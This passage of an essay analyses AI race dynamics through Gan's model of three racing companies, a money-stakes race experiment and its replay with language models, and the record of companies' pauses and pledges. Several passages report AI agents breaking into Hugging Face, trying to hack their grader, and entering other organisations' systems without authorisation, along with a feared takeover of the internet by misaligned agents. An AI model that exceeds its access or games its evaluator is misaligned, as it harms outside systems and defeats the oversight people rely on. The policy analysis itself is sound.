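Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and a rival may learn about a model only on release. Until then, a company that breaks an understanding can race unseen, and it keeps its lead after the rival finds out and starts racing too. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if this delay in detection is short enough. With the growth rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.6,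 where 1 is the time a racing company needs to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is less than 0.1, because a company loses less by starting a race when the danger is smaller, so even a short period of secrecy makes cheating worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals was dangerous, but in their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other.

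### Gan's three racing companies

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons a company moves faster than is best for the industry as a whole. One is the *contest*, in which a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a prize at its rivals' expense. The other is the *hazard externality*, the part of the danger from a company's speed that falls on other companies.

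The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research, devote 5 percent to safety research, and use the rest to serve customers. Both using a capable model and training a stronger one create danger. Knowledge from safety research accumulates, and a year of research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

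Compute doubles every six months, so a slow company has far more compute by the time it reaches the later stages. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the period from 18 months to only about 22.

Each company tries to maximise:

payoff = (chance that no catastrophe occurs) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

Here T is the month in which the company finishes, and r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. B is what each surviving company is worth without the prize. Π is the prize for commercial leadership, worth three times B, and p is the company's chance of winning it. A one-month head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year head start by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win the prize 55 percent of the time.

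Suppose the companies are level and one of them can finish a month earlier. Its chance of winning rises by about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of its expected stake of 2B. Getting the money a month sooner is worth another 0.25 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

The extra speed also puts all three companies in more danger, but the company counts only the threat to its own stake, which is a third of the total. It therefore goes faster until another month of delay would remove three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, of hazard. Gan calls this figure the hurdle for accepting a month of delay. In general,

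racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, κ is the strength of the contest (0.075 a month) and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). A hurdle of 1 percent means that an extra month must lower the total hazard by 0.01. Hazard adds up over time, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

Without the contest, a company gains only 0.25 percent by moving a month faster but still ignores two thirds of the danger, so its hurdle is 0.75 percent. Under a common rule that moves all the companies together, no company gets a head start and the hurdle reflects all the danger, so it is 0.25 percent.

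| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row shows the common rule that is best for the companies' own future value. It cuts the share of compute for capability research more than 800-fold. If a common rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best one would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. That is a large improvement on 75 percent, but most of the drop from 75 to 6 percent depends on companies waiting for years.

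### How much of the added risk comes from the contest?

Racing adds about 69 percentage points to the risk under a common rule. If a policy removed the contest and left the hazard externality alone, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. The contest's share of the gap is then

(75.0 − 11.8) / (75.0 − 5.8) = 91 percent

If a policy had already removed the hazard externality, the risk would have fallen to 33 percent. Removing the contest would then lower it to 6 percent, closing only 39 percent of the gap. The contest's Shapley value is the average of 91 and 39 percent, or 65 percent of the gap.

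The order matters so much because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. Without the contest, the company gains little from speed, so there is little to multiply. If the externality is removed instead, the company still has that gain but weighs it against all the danger it creates.

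The contest accounts for less of the added risk if the technology is less dangerous. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe when companies race. A common rule lowers this to about 4 percent, so racing adds 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the earlier exercise. The contest accounts for 69 percent of this increase if it is removed before the hazard externality and 20 percent if it is removed after, or 44 percent on average. By this average, the hazard externality explains more of the added risk than the contest does.

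A regulator should care about the order that policy could actually follow. Companies could weaken the contest by agreeing to share the prize, as in Bova and colleagues' windfall clause, while still ignoring the danger to one another. A law that made each company pay for the danger it poses to its rivals would address that danger but leave the contest in place. Going by the table, if the government could do only one, ending the contest would improve safety much more than such a law.

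### More companies, and one careful company

In Gan's baseline, the number of companies doesn't change the total danger if they all choose the same research share. Two racing companies devote 11 percent of compute to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. Three devote 50 percent, and the chance is 75 percent. Four or five devote all but the 5 percent for safety, and the chance is 81 percent. Adding a company strengthens the incentive to do research because it gives each of the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the danger that each takes into account.

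If each extra company instead brings a fixed amount of new danger, companies may devote less to capability research as their number grows. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates as the number of companies goes from one to five. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, though companies in their model divide a fixed pool of resources, while each new company in Gan's brings its own compute. Polborn's result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that fewer rivals are generally safer.

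One careful company reduces the chance of catastrophe, but much less than a common rule does. If one of the three companies cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the level in the best common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the company cuts its share only to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do the same.

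An 18-point reduction in risk is still a lot for one company to achieve alone, and a third of the companies could hardly have produced much more than a third of the benefit. But the company would finish about four years after its rivals, which would cut its chance of winning the prize from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its payoff would fall by roughly a fifth, even though its chance of surviving would rise from 25 to 43 percent. To choose this, a leader would have to give survival, including everyone else's, more weight than it has in the payoff formula.

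Whether rivals follow a careful company depends on the size of the prize. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down when a company makes a credible commitment to safety. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of companies. With three companies, that threshold is 3B, the value Gan assumes, so rivals at first do not react. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up.

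A voluntary pledge by all three to go slowly would not last either, since each could gain by speeding up again. An agreement that did not restrict research shares, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that six companies signed in September 2026, also would not slow the race.

Gan finds one alternative to a common rule, an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. No company could then get ahead, so the contest would end. Each company's research would also move all the companies forward together, so a company that slowed down would slow everyone and get the full benefit in safety. The resulting pace would be the same as under the best common rule.

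Real companies would publish late and keep some research private, which would restore some of the competition. Foreign rivals would also read the published findings. Gan's model includes the danger from misaligned systems but not the harm people could do with published methods. Imagining complete openness therefore helps show why companies race, but the model is not enough reason to recommend it.

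### How far to trust the numbers

The main inputs to Gan's model come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the 18-month period, the three companies, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and a 40 percent chance under strict regulation. These inputs are judgments used in a worked example. Gan notes that in surveys, AI researchers gave median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although the surveys did not cover a race at full speed.

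Gan also assumes that racing companies devote half of their compute to capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. At that share, another month of delay would remove 8.3 percent of hazard. Discounting and the hazard externality explain why a company would refuse a month of delay that removed up to 0.75 percent, so the model attributes the rest of the gap to the contest. The contest's large role therefore follows partly from the assumed research share. Nobody measured how much a month's head start is worth to OpenAI or Anthropic.

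This method also assumes that leaders know how dangerous the race is. If the risk were 10 percent, another month of delay would remove only 0.63 percent of hazard, and companies would devote more than half of their compute to capability research even without competition. If the true risk is 75 percent but a chief executive believes it is 10 percent, ending the competition would not slow that company below the assumed racing speed. The company would be racing because of its leader's mistaken belief, and anyone using the model would wrongly attribute the race to competition.

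Three other simplifications affect how companies behave. The payoff leaves out customers, so companies earn nothing from the compute that serves them. If they did, they might take less of it for research, or they might race harder because better models attract more customers. Safety research is fixed at 5 percent because a company free to choose would move all its customers' compute into safety, which no real company does. When Gan requires larger shares, racing companies go faster, which offsets part of the benefit. Each company also chooses a single research share for the whole period, so companies cannot respond to each other as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

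The direction of the results is fairly robust. In every case Gan reports, racing companies go faster than a common rule would allow. If racing companies devote 25 or 75 percent of compute to capability research instead of 50, removing the contest first still closes 90 to 92 percent of the gap. If the period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the contest's average share over both orders of removal rises slightly, from 65 to 69 percent. For periods shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed racing speed. When Gan keeps the original strength for these periods, companies race as fast as they can, and removing the contest first still closes about 91 percent of the gap.

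The contest's share of the gap is much less stable when the danger changes. When the contest is removed first, it accounts for 58 percent of the gap if the risk from racing is 20 percent, 35 percent if the risk is 15 percent, and none if the risk is about 11.8 percent. The amount of risk also depends heavily on the contest's strength, the input with the least evidence behind it. Racing carries a 49 percent chance of catastrophe if the contest is half as strong and an 81 percent chance if it is twice as strong.

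All of these results require safety researchers to learn something useful during the extra months. If they learned nothing, delay would only mean more time with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

The productivity of safety research also affects the comparison between competition and technical work. If better methods made each month of safety research twice as productive, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75 to 32 percent. Racing companies would respond by putting all the compute they could into capability research, which would bring the risk back up to 44 percent. That is still slightly lower than the 49 percent from halving the strength of the contest, though the model doesn't cover which would be easier to achieve. With both the more productive research and the best common rule, the risk would be 3.5 percent.

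## How do people and companies behave under competition?

Race models assume that developers accept more danger when a rival might otherwise win. Researchers have tested something close to this assumption by paying people to race each other in experiments, and economists have studied safety in older industries with varying degrees of competition. The AI companies' record is short, and it is hard to interpret because their leaders respond to rivals and follow their own preferences at the same time.

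### A race played for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online each ran an imaginary company in a race against one rival. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either a Safe move, which took them 1 step forward, or an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points each round. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

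Each Unsafe move raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a winner who chose Unsafe every time, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For a winner who chose it half the time, the chance was half as high. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

If both players stick to one move throughout, these rules give a player the following average earnings in points:

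| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, choosing Unsafe earns a player more whatever the rival does. At the higher maximum risks, a player earns more by staying Safe if the rival does too, but a player who always stays Safe against an Unsafe rival earns almost nothing. Caution therefore depends partly on trust, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and restraint can both be stable.

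At 90 percent, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe can do even better by choosing Safe once and Unsafe from then on. That player loses the race by half a step but keeps 16.6 points. This strategy works only because the loser in the game faces no risk of a setback, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI company would hit its rivals too.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. But participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play.

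The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Higher personal risk may have made people somewhat more careful. But about 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in behaviour is not statistically significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality and other traits.

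### How players reacted to their rivals

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. Such findings need to be tested on new data, because anyone who checks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. An opponent's Unsafe move in the previous round has a coefficient of 0.607, which is a change in the logarithm of the odds that a player chooses Unsafe. The corresponding odds ratio is

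e^0.607 ≈ 1.83

A player whose own last move was Safe, and who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, would choose it about 65 percent of the time after an opponent's Unsafe move. The odds ratio behind this estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.26 to 2.67.

The association is weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows each pair its own underlying tendency towards Unsafe play. The coefficient there is 0.282 (odds ratio 1.33), which narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may come from differences between pairs rather than from players reacting to each other.

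Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but less consistently than the paper's title suggests. When both players had last chosen Safe, being one step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is no longer statistically significant when the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

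Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. A more basic limit is that every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment cannot measure how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. It does give some evidence of how people treat a rival once they are racing.

The result about gambles also doesn't mean that leaders' priorities are unimportant. Choosing among gambles worth up to £1.40 reveals something about a person's attitude to small financial risks, but a cautious chief executive differs from a reckless one largely in concern for other people's safety. Participants couldn't express that concern in the game, because a setback harmed only the player who suffered it.

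### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the race again with seven language models as players. Every model faced the same rules and payoffs, but over the first five rounds the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. At least in a game, then, differences among AI systems can produce large differences in behaviour even when competition is identical.

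The models' play differed more than the averages show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time overall, but almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People chose almost the same way at the two higher maximum risks. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it predicted very little for GPT-5-nano, which mostly chose Safe.

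The researchers also varied a sentence in the prompt that described the company executive's appetite for risk. Replacing the most cautious of six descriptions with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some increase is expected from an instruction to favour risk, but one this large shows how easily whoever writes the prompt can override the pressures in the game.

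Adding rivals had no such clear effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. One would expect a rise based on Gan's model and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But each added player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of another rival.

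It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent. Its play also depended on which letter stood for the Safe move, though the letter makes no difference to the game. The seven main models may have done better, but the results depend too much on wording to predict how an AI system would advise a company in a real race.

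### Safety in other competitive industries

Players in these experiments could lose at most a few pounds. Businesses that test cars, run reactors and fly passengers have much more at stake, and economists have measured how competition or financial pressure affects their safety. The results are mixed.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) report that competition made vehicle inspectors more lenient. They analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing facilities in New York State. Facilities with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers want their cars to pass, while the exhaust affects everyone nearby, so a garage that tests honestly can lose customers to a more lenient competitor.

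Nuclear power gives a more encouraging result. When US states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors before and after their sale with reactors that were not sold. Safety did not get worse, and by some measures it improved, even though the reactors generated more electricity. Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. A likely reason they didn't is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down for a fault, so profit and safety often required the same maintenance.

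In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially the small ones. This is evidence about financial strain, which can come from competition but also from other causes, such as a recession or bad management.

Parts of the AI business resemble each of these industries. Some customers may want a model that refuses less or works with less supervision. Like drivers at a test centre, they can easily switch to another company, and outsiders bear much of the risk. A model that makes mistakes in a customer's accounts is more like a faulty reactor, because the mistakes hurt the customer and the developer loses business too. The airline result suggests watching AI companies that are short of money especially closely, although the largest ones have not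 had much trouble raising it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September 2026, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

AI differs from these industries in two ways that make the comparison less reassuring. Federal inspectors work inside every US nuclear plant, and their agency can order a shutdown, so reactor owners competed under strict common rules. These industries also offered no large prize for being first. Power companies competed to sell electricity, but none could lock the others out of the market by reaching a new level of output a month early. The studies therefore provide evidence mostly about everyday commercial pressure, and little about the race to be first, which causes most of the risk in Gan's baseline.

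### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some AI companies' safety rules let them relax their safeguards in response to what competitors do. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could weaken its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, allowed a similar adjustment if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

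The reasoning is sound for one company considering one rival, but if every company adopts it, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them, much as the most reckless player determines the danger in Polborn's model. The clauses are good evidence that leaders expected competition to affect them, but they do not show that any company has used one.

Companies can also write rules that reduce competition. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise is hard to enforce because OpenAI's leaders decide whether a rival shares the company's values.

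In February 2026, Anthropic went further than an escape clause and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. TIME reported that Anthropic instead promised a delay if its leaders both considered the company ahead in the race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. Under such a policy, a company that is behind or level with a rival can carry on even if it thinks the danger is serious.

OpenAI also cut the time it spent on safety tests. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People familiar with the tests blamed the pressure to release models quickly. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made evaluation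 more efficient. Automation could explain part of the reduction, but it helps less with dangers that testers discover only by exploring a model for weeks.

More recently, Basu described a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems. Competition could have made the executives impatient, but they might equally have disbelieved the warnings, and they might have ignored them even without rivals.

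### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI's leaders have also paused work when no law required it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour.

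OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When work resumed, OpenAI ran its frontier training without live internet access and added a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI has not published a figure for lost sales or lost progress, and outsiders can find few signs of either. The company kept selling its existing models while it paused the training of future ones. On 29 September, in the middle of the second pause, it held its annual developer event and, as Basu reports, unveiled several new products, including a personal assistant. It was reportedly seeking its $30 billion at about the same time.

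Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the competitive cost. If the two pauses delayed OpenAI's whole schedule by 26 days, its chance of winning the prize in a race between three evenly matched companies would fall from 33.3 to 31.9 percent, lowering the prize's expected value by about 4.2 percent. A 26-day delay is probably too pessimistic, because the August pause covered only some training. The prize is only half of what the company has at stake, so the lower chance of winning would cost it about 2.1 percent of the total, and getting the money later would cost another 0.2 percent. If the total stake were equal to the $1.4 trillion valuation, the combined loss of 2.3 percent would be around $32 billion. But the strength of the contest in Gan's model is an assumption, and nothing in the reported valuation suggests that investors expected a loss of that size.

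OpenAI may also have gained something by stopping. Amodei writes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. A company cannot learn much from training runs in which models attack the scoring system, so some of the lost time might have been wasted anyway. OpenAI also had its reputation to protect. The pauses show that competition did not prevent OpenAI from stopping briefly after serious incidents, but they are weaker evidence that its leaders would give up a lasting lead to protect other people.

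In September, Altman accepted another delay, saying OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This may have reduced the company's access to capital, but the private fundraising made up for at least part of that. A company under investigation by reporters also has ordinary financial reasons to wait.

Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. It did, however, report four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In September, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Although OpenAI and Anthropic had similar competitors, they made different decisions, which suggests that their leaders had some room to choose. But the incident at OpenAI was more severe, so the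 contrast does not show which company's leaders care more about safety.

### What companies say they cannot do alone

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would change which company led the field without bringing about the wider deliberation needed (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. In the same week, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

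More than 1,200 AI company employees signed the July statement calling for tools to slow development. According to Fortune, they included senior people at competing firms, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an explosion in AI capability to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and argued that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Altman took a milder position, saying that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

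In September, Amodei turned the general request into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says AI capabilities must improve more slowly because AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and because a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident but more capable could cause catastrophic damage. He fears that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

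The plan separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it says it cannot. It has committed on its own to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. A later step would limit the rate of progress and requires companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government support where the law makes this difficult. A further step involves agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has acted alone to make its conduct easier to check, but the measures that might make it lose its lead depend on others joining.

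US antitrust law restricts cooperation among competitors, which is an obstacle to some agreements between companies and can explain why rivals hesitate to sign them. Lawfare discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause, and the others would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause under public pressure, there is little legal concern because there is no agreement to challenge. Antitrust law therefore doesn't explain why a company declines to slow down by itself.

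On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of control: developers of frontier models should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. They should also make sure that their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.

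The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Any of the six could have adopted all four layers without the others, and audits do not make a company fall behind its competitors. The measures might still make a slowdown more feasible later. If companies let outsiders inspect their work, cheating would be easier to detect, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster detection can make restraint stable. But so far the companies have agreed only to inspection, not to the limits on speed that Amodei says they cannot adopt alone.

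When leaders say they cannot slow down alone, they may mean that doing so would be useless or that they would lose too much. In Gan's model, a single careful company reduces the risk considerably but gives up nearly all its chance of winning, which suggests that the first claim is exaggerated. The prospect of losing is a much more plausible reason for not slowing down, but unwillingness to accept that loss is partly a matter of priorities.

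### Is competition an excuse?

Critics doubt that competition is forcing Anthropic to race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and thinks that a few unrestrained companies fighting for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning this race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a share sale approaching. Karpf concludes that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, so the heads of three competing companies had endorsed slowing down while their companies kept racing. Rivals trapped in a race would behave this way, but so would people who enjoy the race and know that agreeing in public has no consequences for them.

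The accusation became more direct on 18 November 2026, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The Next Web (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reported that the statement's signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

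If the accusation is right, competition is a poor defence. A company trying to build something first cannot put all the blame on those behind it, and it adds to the pressure on them by setting the pace. But a leading company still faces competition if the runner-up is close, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Neither side has given data to show whether Anthropic's lead is large enough to let it be more cautious.

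In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that a safety-conscious company can raise standards across the rest of the industry, and that it has more influence if it is ahead. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few conversations like this, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

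The hiring story describes a plausible way for competition to improve safety, because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. But it comes from the person with the most reason to believe it, and rivals can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Outside evaluation may be an example of competition improving safety. Anthropic committed to it in mid-September, and all six companies endorsed independent audits two weeks later. They did so at the White House after a run of embarrassing incidents, though, and those circumstances might have produced the same promise without Anthropic's commitment.

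Beliefs about safety complicate the argument further. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. If the optimism is mistaken, Anthropic could be going too fast even with admirable priorities and no pressure from rivals, and convincing Amodei of the mistake would then do more good than removing Anthropic's competitors.

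### Separating pressure from preference

Either competition or a company's own priorities could explain most events in this record. A company that weakens a promise because of its rivals behaves the same way as one that no longer wanted to keep the promise and used its rivals as an excuse. Public support for a slowdown is also weak evidence, because a company gives up little by expressing it. Pauses are more informative because the company loses time, but OpenAI's were short and followed incidents that gave it other reasons to stop.

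Comparing the same company at different times is somewhat more informative, because its leaders stay roughly the same while the market changes. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become a worldwide success. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed by then. Competition, and not priorities alone, seems to have changed the company's decision, although Anthropic had also had a year to study the model and needed money to train larger ones.

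OpenAI's move to shorter tests fits the same pattern. Altman ran the company when it tested GPT-4 for six months and when it tested later models for days, and the market became far more crowded in between. But OpenAI also replaced most of its board, automated some of its tests and gained experience with earlier models. A researcher could better separate these possible causes with internal records of why executives chose each release date, written before anyone had to defend the decision.

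Cases in which leadership differs but competition stays the same are harder to find. OpenAI and Anthropic have different leaders and face much the same market, but they also differ in ownership, customers and the faults of their models. The record is strong enough to show that leaders have some choice about pausing for a few weeks, even under competition. It doesn't show whether they could sustain a year-long pause, because no leading company has tried one.

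Anthropic's February policy could eventually provide a better test. The conditions TIME described for a delay may already be nearly met if the company is ahead and its leaders consider the risk of catastrophe significant, as Amodei's essays suggest they do. A long delay would be much stronger evidence of priorities independent of competition than OpenAI's twelve days in September. If Anthropic instead decided its lead was too small to justify a delay, outsiders would need to see how it measured that lead before accepting competition as the reason.

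## How much does the division of compute change the risk?

Leaders who fear a catastrophe can move compute into safety research without stopping work. Companies have published few figures on how much compute they give to safety research, and nobody has measured how much a larger amount would lower the risk. In Gan's models, a larger amount lowers the risk a good deal, though competing companies undo part of the benefit by going faster.

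### What became of OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI made its 20 percent pledge in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment under its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never got close to 20 percent in the company's quarterly compute budgets, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

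Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. But Leike had already complained publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, who then returned. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team's share of compute depended partly on having an ally near the top of the company, and competition alone does not explain the shortage.

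The wording of the pledge also made it hard to check. One source told Kahn that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the compute in the last year.

The total was fixed too, at the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the company could have kept its promise in full and still ended up with a very small share of its compute going to safety. If it had kept a fifth of that original compute running for safety research while its overall capacity doubled every year, the team would have had 10 percent of the company's compute after one year and just over 1 percent after four.

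By the following summer, OpenAI was describing the pledge more broadly. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told US lawmakers that it would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety-related research" over multiple years. That phrase covers much more than controlling superintelligence, so OpenAI could have counted work it had already planned.

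### What the published percentages measure

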